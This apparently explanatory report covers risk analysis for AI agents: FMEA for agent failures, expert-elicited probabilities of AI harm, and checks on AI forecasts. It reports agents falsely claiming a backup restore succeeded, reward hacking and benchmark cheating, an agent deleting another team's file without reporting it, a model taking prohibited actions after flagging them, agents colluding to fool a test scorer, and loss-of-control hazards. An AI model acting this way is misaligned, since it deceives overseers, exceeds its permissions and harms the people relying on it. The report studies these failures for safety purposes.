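| Negligible | Little effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

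Boston and colleagues tested the method on a simulated audit of 120 fictional companies, with ten documents for each. For 100 of the companies, the agent processed one error-free set and another with a single planted error, such as a wrong total. It found none of the planted errors. The agent had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the part that compared documents received nothing to compare them with.

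The monitors produced 10,453 warnings. The method sent 243 of them to people, a 43-fold reduction, and left the rest to automatic tracking. However, 220 of the 243 came from a flaw in the simulator. It had counted hidden system files as documents, so a monitor reported missing documents on every run. The other 23 were about the agent itself.

The reduction also depends on severity levels that the researchers suggested for each monitor in advance, and the results match those levels exactly. The invoice fault produced 10,057 warnings, all rated Marginal, so none went to a person. Yet the fault helped cause the agent to miss every planted error, and missing significant findings is Critical by the method's definition. A person should read such a repeated warning at least once, and an ordinary FMEA would list the fault on its own line.

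The trial used only severity. Boston and colleagues explain that probability and exposure require information from real deployments, such as how often a failure recurs across versions. Their results therefore provide no evidence that FMEA can estimate how likely an agent is to fail.

### A false report on the form

According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the most common failures of this kind are simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task. Suppose a company has an agent test its backups every night. A line of its FMEA might look like this:

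| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Restore the latest backup to a spare server and report whether it worked |
| Failure mode | The agent reports a successful restore that it did not complete |
| Effect | The company finds out that its backups are useless when it needs one |
| Cause | The restore times out, and the instructions don't cover that case |
| Prevention control | An instruction to report only completed tests |
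| Detection control | An employee reads the report |

Rating the nightly test as a function is more useful than rating the AI model as a component, because the same model may also write code and answer customers, and one rating can't describe all of that work. The team can then include everything the test depends on, such as the software that runs the agent's commands and the employee who reads the report.

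The cause of a false report is harder to establish than the cause of a mechanical failure, because the company can't inspect the model for a fault the way an engineer can inspect a broken valve for a crack. The model may have made the false report because training rewarded claims of success, but the company can't check this or retrain the model. It can fix the timeout, so the timeout belongs on the form as the cause.

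The occurrence rating depends on what the team counts as an opportunity to fail. Suppose the restore times out on 1 night in 50, and the agent falsely reports success after 1 in 10 timeouts. That is 1 false report per 500 nights, and if the nights are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 52%. If the team rounds up on the traditional chart, the same failure gets an occurrence rating of 8 when counted by timeout, 5 by night and 10 by year.

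Detection has to rely on something other than the agent's own report. The message "Restore successful" reads the same whether or not it is true, so the employee's check should get a detection rating of 10. A separate program that counts the records on the spare server might lower the rating to 2.

If the severity is 8, the line gets a High action priority before the repair, whichever unit of opportunity the team chose. After the repair, the priority drops to Medium if the occurrence rating is 5 but stays High if the rating is 8 or 10. The team should therefore write the unit next to the occurrence rating.

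### Cheating rates from tests

A completely new agent would get an occurrence rating of 10 on the carmakers' chart, but for some failures a team can now use counts instead. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. In one example, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results by model, from GPT-6.2 Astra with the least reward hacking to Gemini 3.8 Flash with the most.

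CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, deliberately includes a shortcut to a ready-made answer in each task and measures how often models take it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 did so at very different rates in certain games and in knowledge work such as writing reports. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and varied how strictly the instructions prohibited cheating.

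| What changed | Source | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Occurrence rating on the traditional chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Fakti.bg | 0.8% | 62.8% | 6 to 10 |
| The kind of task | Infobae | 5% | 100% | 7 to 10 |
| The instructions | Kouremetis | 8.5% | 33.0% | 8 to 9 |
| The version, Claude Opus 5.5 or 5 | Faisal | 4.1% | 14.1% | 7 to 9 |

A rate from one of these tests is better evidence than a team's guess, but only for conditions like those of the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 11% on CheatBench, almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan's figure also has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers occurrence ratings from 6 to 8.

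Every CheatBench task also includes a shortcut, while real work may rarely offer one. In the backup example, the agent has a reason to report falsely on only 1 night in 50. If it did so on those nights at Gray Swan's rate, the company could expect a false report about once in 1,220 nights, or about once in 455 at CheatBench's rate. The chance of at least one false report in a year would be 26% at Gray Swan's rate and 55% at CheatBench's.

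Neither test involved backups, and Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than false reporting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks closer to this one, where the shortcuts include skipping a verification step. The company could get better data by deliberately interrupting 200 restores and counting the false reports.

Counts can also be too low if some cheating goes unnoticed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions, and describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Suppose a monitor flags 8 runs in 1,000. The true number is 10 if it catches 80% of the cheating, but 40 if it catches only 20%. FMEA teams rate occurrence and detection as if they were independent, but a failure that is hard to detect also looks rarer than it is.

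Published audits can differ widely for such reasons. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under baseline conditions, and contrasts this with an audit by NIST, the American standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of the logs from a set of hacking exercises. NIST warns that its review tool can miss cases. The two rates also have different denominators, since the first is a share of successful attempts and the second is a share of all logs.

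The hacking exercises also show that an instruction can be a weak prevention control. Under the strictest warning, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so reducing one failure mode in an FMEA can raise the occurrence of another. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway.

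Counting failures works when they are detectable and common enough to appear in a few hundred runs. This rules out deceptive alignment, because a model that successfully hid its aims would not be counted as a failure.

### New versions and recognisable tests

A company that relies on an outside AI model may get a different one several times a year. The newer Opus cheated less than its predecessor, but the next version could be worse, or could fail in ways the FMEA form doesn't list. The form should name the model version, and the team should repeat its tests when the version changes.

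A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. FMEA usually allows successful tests to lower a rating, which assumes that the product can't recognise them. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. In tests, the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4%. On the traditional chart, that would lower the occurrence rating from 9 to 6. But OpenAI cautions that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. That would also weaken any statistical limit based on the tests.

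### Hazards without a broken part

Some failures appear only when agents work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats these as a separate group of failure modes. Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. An FMEA that examined one agent at a time would have had no obvious place to list this failure.

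In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using FMEA for this reason. They studied how a leading AI company could lose control of a coding agent it uses internally, meaning that staff could no longer check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no internal data from any company, so they modelled a typical company from public documents.

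Three methods were used that cover people and rules as well as software. One of them, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), maps who controls what and identifies how each command could be unsafe. For example, safety staff can shut an agent down, but the command is useless if it arrives after the damage is done. The command can arrive late even if no part breaks, because a warning may sit in a queue or the approval procedure may take too long.

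Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to find ordinary variations in daily work that become dangerous in combination. For example, staff might grant more exceptions to an AI agent's permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but staff make them all under the same pressure to save time, so several safeguards weaken together. Switching to a new model can create a similar weakness immediately if the monitoring was calibrated for the old one.

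The remaining method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), checks published policies for missing responsibilities. It found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to reduce it, though companies may have an unpublished role with that authority.

Carlucci and colleagues did not run an FMEA on the same system, so their study can't show that an FMEA would have missed these hazards. A team that listed "shut down the agent" as a function could easily write "too late" as a failure mode. The gradual weakening of several safeguards is harder to record in an FMEA, which treats each cause separately. FRAM is also limited, because it assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards.

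None of this gives a company a probability. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no catastrophic loss of control has happened, that there is no established way to divide one into measurable steps, and that tests of models' tendencies are still immature. They declined to rate any hazard's likelihood because numbers based on public records would look better grounded than they were. They also expect other analysts to find different hazards in the same sources.

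### Language models as FMEA writers

Language models can now draft an FMEA form. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools that generate failure modes, causes and effects. These tools save time and can suggest failures a team hadn't considered, but people have to check their severity, occurrence and detection ratings because they are inconsistent. The tools are also less reliable for systems at an early stage, when a team needs the most help, because failure data is scarce.

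It makes sense to use a language model to lengthen the list of failure modes, but to base the ratings on human judgment and test data. The overlap between two teams' lists indicates how much both have missed only if the teams searched separately, and lists that start from the same model's suggestions will overlap more than they should. Carlucci and colleagues, who had a language model propose some of their scenarios, warn that such help can skew which ones analysts consider.

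Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two teams would give the same AI system similar FMEA ratings. Boston and colleagues report no such test of their severity levels. Shebl's two hospital teams listed mostly different failures for a drug process they knew well. A company therefore has little reason to assume that two teams would agree about an AI agent.

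## Elicited probabilities of harm from frontier AI

A company can use FMEA to decide which of an AI agent's failures to fix first, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires knowing how likely serious harm is. Researchers have begun to ask panels of experts to estimate that likelihood. One project covered a single step of a cyberattack, and another covered 24 broad kinds of harm.

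### Who wants the numbers

The American aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies' safety frameworks instead set thresholds for what a model can do, and list the safeguards to add when a model reaches one. Murray and colleagues object in their methodology paper that capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who misuses the model, against whom and how. They want risk estimates that regulators and developers could compare with a limit.

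According to Murray and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic modelling of potential harms and treats four areas as systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This emphasis doesn't show that the EU requires numerical probabilities, because a company can model how a harm might come about without quantifying it.

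### One step of a cyberattack

In a small 2025 pilot by SaferAI, a research organisation, Murray and colleagues divided a criminal attack on a large company into six components. They asked experts to estimate one of them, the chance that the criminals succeed in creating and deploying malware. Of the 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI they invited, eleven accepted, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misread the question.

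The researchers told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI, an estimate that professional forecasters had made in another study. They then presented five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking tests for AI models. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The table shows the final estimates in the two discussion groups. Two experts have estimates only for the first two exercises.

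| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a 30–35% chance with the models of the time, which could reliably solve exercises lasting up to about half an hour, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

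The figures for the hardest exercise come from only five people, none of whom gave an answer near the 58% average. The median is 70%, but it would have been 38% if one member of the first group had agreed with the second group. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 35% to 81%. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the five answers as independent even though the members of each group had been talking to each other.

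The reasons for the disagreement are more informative than the average estimate. The first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The second group replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while a real attack involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. More hacking exercises would not settle this, but an uplift study might, because it compares how people do on realistic tasks with and without a model.

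It isn't clear whether discussion made the groups' estimates diverge. Their private first estimates for the second exercise already differed, ranging from 35% to 55% in one group and from 25% to 30% in the other. Both groups had discussed the first exercise by then, so the gap could have come from that discussion or from who happened to be in each group.

### Anchors, order and time

The experts anchored strongly on the baseline they were given. On the easiest exercise, every final answer was between 25.5% and 30%, including that of an expert who had started at 75%. A shared baseline makes sense when the aim is to measure what AI adds, but any error in it carries over to the results. Suppose the true chance without AI is 5%. The experts' answers could mean that models of the time added 5 to 10 percentage points, which would make the chance with AI 10–15%, or that those models multiplied the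 chance by 1.2 to 1.4, which would make it only 6–7%.

The exercises also came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time, though they didn't always do so. Among the five who gave estimates for both the second and third exercises, the average fell from 36% to 35%, even though the third had taken the fastest human team almost three times as long. One expert explained that the third was more tedious but required less creativity. Presenting the exercises in random order would have reduced the pressure to raise estimates.

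For each exercise, the experts had only seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. They were still asking how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Experts who assumed different answers could give different estimates even if they agreed about AI.

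Finally, the estimates assume that the criminals have full access to the model's abilities, for example by bypassing its safeguards. If they had only an even chance of getting that access, the 58% would fall to about 42%, halfway to the baseline.

### From one step to a yearly loss

To turn such answers into an estimate of risk, Murray and colleagues proposed a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that together represent the area of risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
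2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each parameter without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as its score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how far a model with a given score would change each parameter. This change is the uplift.
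6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of yearly losses.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected loss is $40 million a year. Now suppose that a model increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, and raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. The expected loss becomes about $130 million a year, more than three times as much, although none of the four factors rises by more than 50%. Errors in the estimates of these factors multiply in the same way.

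The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack. If *B* is the model's benchmark score and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the steps, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1 \mid B)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, B)\cdots P(s_n \mid s_{n-1}, B)$$

The pilot's question about malware was one term in such a product.

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who expects AI to increase one parameter a lot may expect the same of the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four parameters and another thinks it changes none. Each draw then gives either 16 times the baseline loss or no change, and the average is 8.5 times the baseline. If the simulation mixed the two experts' answers within a draw, the average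 would be about five times the baseline, and the 16-fold increase would appear in 1 draw in 16 instead of 1 in 2.

When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up the estimates for its benchmark score without reconvening the panel. But this relies on the link between benchmark scores and real attacks, which the pilot's two groups disagreed about.

### Nine experts, 50 estimates each

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware is software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

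A single scenario required 50 estimates, because the experts judged ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. They answered the four-step question for each estimate, so they had to supply 200 numbers as well as their reasons. They did this twice, with a discussion in between led by superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

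To save time, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Leaving out one such step has little effect on the estimate, because AI could raise its success rate by a factor of at most 1.18. But if an attack has three such steps, the combined factor could reach 1.6.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of quantities also diverged more as the assumed model became more capable. The difference may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The quantities matter just as much as the probabilities in estimating yearly losses, since a tenfold disagreement about damage leads to a tenfold disagreement about the estimated loss.

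The researchers had no true values to test the experts' calibration against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. A low value suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range may be right.

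Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

The losses simulated from the panel's answers were very skewed. The average was higher than the 75th percentile, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. A company that budgeted for the average would have enough money in at least three-quarters of the simulated years, but could be far short in the rest.

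The estimated risk with the best AI available in October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in two. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete a little over half of Cybench. The human panel covered only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, so these results are mostly not a finding about expert opinion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and present them as a starting point for others to criticise.

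### 272 experts and 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a team led by researchers at MIT, asked many more people a much broader question. In their Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons behind them, as Rowe and Wright recommend.

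The experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* explains that, for each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

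The scale covers ten areas of harm. Two of them are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

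Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
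| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far it might be from the truth, because the experts may share a mistaken belief.

Between the two scenarios, precautions lowered the experts' average severity rating for every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by as much as 10 percentage points. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts may have pictured different precautions, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. The main results don't show how the estimates changed from round to round, so readers can't tell how much exchanging reasons altered the experts' views.

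### What counts as a catastrophe

A "catastrophe" can be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and treating the two as equal values a life at $100,000. The same level also includes "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts who both answered 20% may have been predicting different events, and the averages don't show which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

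Some experts also seem to have added up many small losses. One, commenting on discrimination by AI, put the total cost of biased decisions in hiring, insurance and loans at more than $2 billion a year. Counted this way, a risk can reach the catastrophic level without any single disaster.

The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. The researchers originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

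The format may have raised the probabilities given to extreme outcomes. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that dividing a range into intervals helps people whose ranges are too narrow. However, someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance and is filling in five boxes with whole numbers must enter 0 or at least 1, and may well enter 5. This could help explain why no risk fell below 5%, even with precautions.

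The ranking shares a problem with FMEA, because average severity counts the five levels as evenly spaced even though the financial thresholds rise about a hundredfold or more from one level to the next. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm and a risk with equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm both average 3, but the expected financial loss is at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion for the second. The top five risks are also nearly tied, with averages from 3.44 to 3.49.

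### Beliefs and frequencies

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. False information could easily cross it, since its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

The makeup of the panel is another reason for caution. Its members are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each also rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. But the researchers chose specialists because people outside a field may not know enough to distinguish among its risks.

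The warning is easy to lose in a summary. The first headline finding on MIT's web page for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, although the sentence below it attributes this to the experts' judgment. The page also says that most established risk frameworks would treat such a probability as "intolerable". The paper's examples of these frameworks come from American agencies responsible for dams, and a dam failure is a much better defined event than any of the 24 risks. A regulator could still reasonably take precautions based on a widely held expert belief, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measured rate.

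### Do the 24 figures fit together?

An analyst can test whether a set of probabilities makes sense as a whole without knowing what will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Few of the experts may have meant to say that. Simply adding the chances gives 180%, which is impossible.

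Neither calculation is valid here because the risks overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, that event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The risks also share causes. For example, competition between developers, itself a listed risk, could make several others worse by encouraging companies to release unsafe systems.

Shared causes can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards are weak everywhere, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise none of them can cause one. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent.

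The published figures give a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from any of the listed risks. That probability is at least as high as the probability for any single risk, so anyone who accepts 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has to accept at least 21.5% for the whole list. The experts' own totals could imply a higher bound. If one expert gives 40% to weapons and 0% to power centralisation, and another gives the reverse, each risk averages only 20%, but both experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 40% or more.

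The total could therefore be anywhere from 21.5% up. Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess the joint probability, and that readers should not take the 18 figures to mean that a catastrophe is very likely. Also asking each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the risks would have given a direct answer and shown whether the experts' separate figures were consistent with their overall view.

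### A step or a ranking

The two designs are useful for different decisions. The SaferAI pilot estimated how likely criminals are to complete a step of an attack if they have a model of a given ability and have completed the earlier steps. A developer can use that number in a larger calculation, and an uplift study could show whether it is roughly right. By itself, the number doesn't predict how many attacks will happen or what they will cost, and an estimate from five people is too uncertain to support a release decision.

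The MIT-led study is better suited to ranking harms by priority, as teams do with FMEA, but its ranking is only partly reliable. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second, and both were also near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. A regulator could be fairly confident that this panel considers the first two among the most serious risks, but not about the order of the rest.

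The broad categories don't match the EU's four areas well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines two of them, so the 21% figure doesn't show whether the experts were more worried about a biological attack or a cyberattack. SaferAI's method separates these threats, but its human panel has covered only one kind of cyberattack.

The Delphi figures would need to be most accurate if a regulator compared them with a numerical limit. Suppose the regulator will accept no more than a 1% chance per year of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's estimate of 21% over five years is about 4.6% per year, well above the limit. If that estimate is ten times too high, the true figure is about 0.4% per year, which is within the limit.

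## Checking AI estimates with forecasts and language-model panels

The MIT-led panel's estimate of a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 can be checked against only one outcome. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 2% will have given that outcome only 1.24 times the probability the panel did. Related questions about AI resolve much sooner and show how well experts and skilled forecasters judge the technology. Researchers have also begun to run panels of language models, which cost so little that an analyst can test them on questions with known answers.

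### Forecasts made in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

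| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four resulted from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

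On green technology, the forecasters instead overestimated progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. An analyst therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that technology always moves faster than experts think.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

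The tournament also compared participants' accuracy on short-term forecasts with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving the most accurate forecasters more weight, as in the Classical Model, would probably leave the panel's estimate of catastrophic risk about the same.

### Forecasts since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. Todd, a member of the panel,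 had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that asked participants to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the newest published survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That survey asked about the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. This measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

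Readers of the newsletter AI Digest did better on some questions. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter asked them to forecast AI progress by the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 responses with the outcomes.

| Question | Who forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Panel experts | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
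| METR 80% task length, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
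| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 2% | about 0.6% |

The programming result is weaker evidence than it appears because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the survey pointed out. The top-scoring model, GPT-5.2, solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and trying several models made a lucky score more likely. Still, Todd puts the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025, so luck can't explain most of the gap.

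The experts' METR forecast hasn't been proven wrong, because it was for the end of the year. But the best result, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, doubled within 18 days. The superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, almost the same as the experts.

FrontierMath is the clearest exception to the pattern of underestimates. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel, and the true figure passed 32% a year early. The AI Digest readers' forecast was almost exactly right. They were mostly early in their careers and followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030. So the choice of panel can matter as much as the procedure for questioning it.

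Three-quarters of these readers gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but their accuracy on other questions doesn't show that they are right about this danger. Readers who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. The tournament had a similar finding about long-term risk.

### From capability to harm

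A forecaster can underestimate a model's capabilities and still overestimate the harm it causes, because harm also depends on use, defences and exposure.

AI's capabilities can advance faster than forecast without its economic effects doing the same. Todd underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, but was right, along with most forecasters, that it wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. But AI companies' revenue grew to almost twice what the AI Digest readers expected, so the use of AI doesn't always lag behind forecasts.

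More direct evidence comes from a biology study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The question was about 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

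Such an estimate combines separate judgments about how soon the models will reach that level and how much the risk rises when they do. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance that models would get there by 2028, with a risk of 1.5% if they did and 0.3% if they didn't. The expert's overall estimate would be 0.42%. If the models got there early, the estimate should rise to 1.5%, about 3.6 times as high. A forecast of test scores can expose the mistake about timing, but it can't show whether 1.5% is right.

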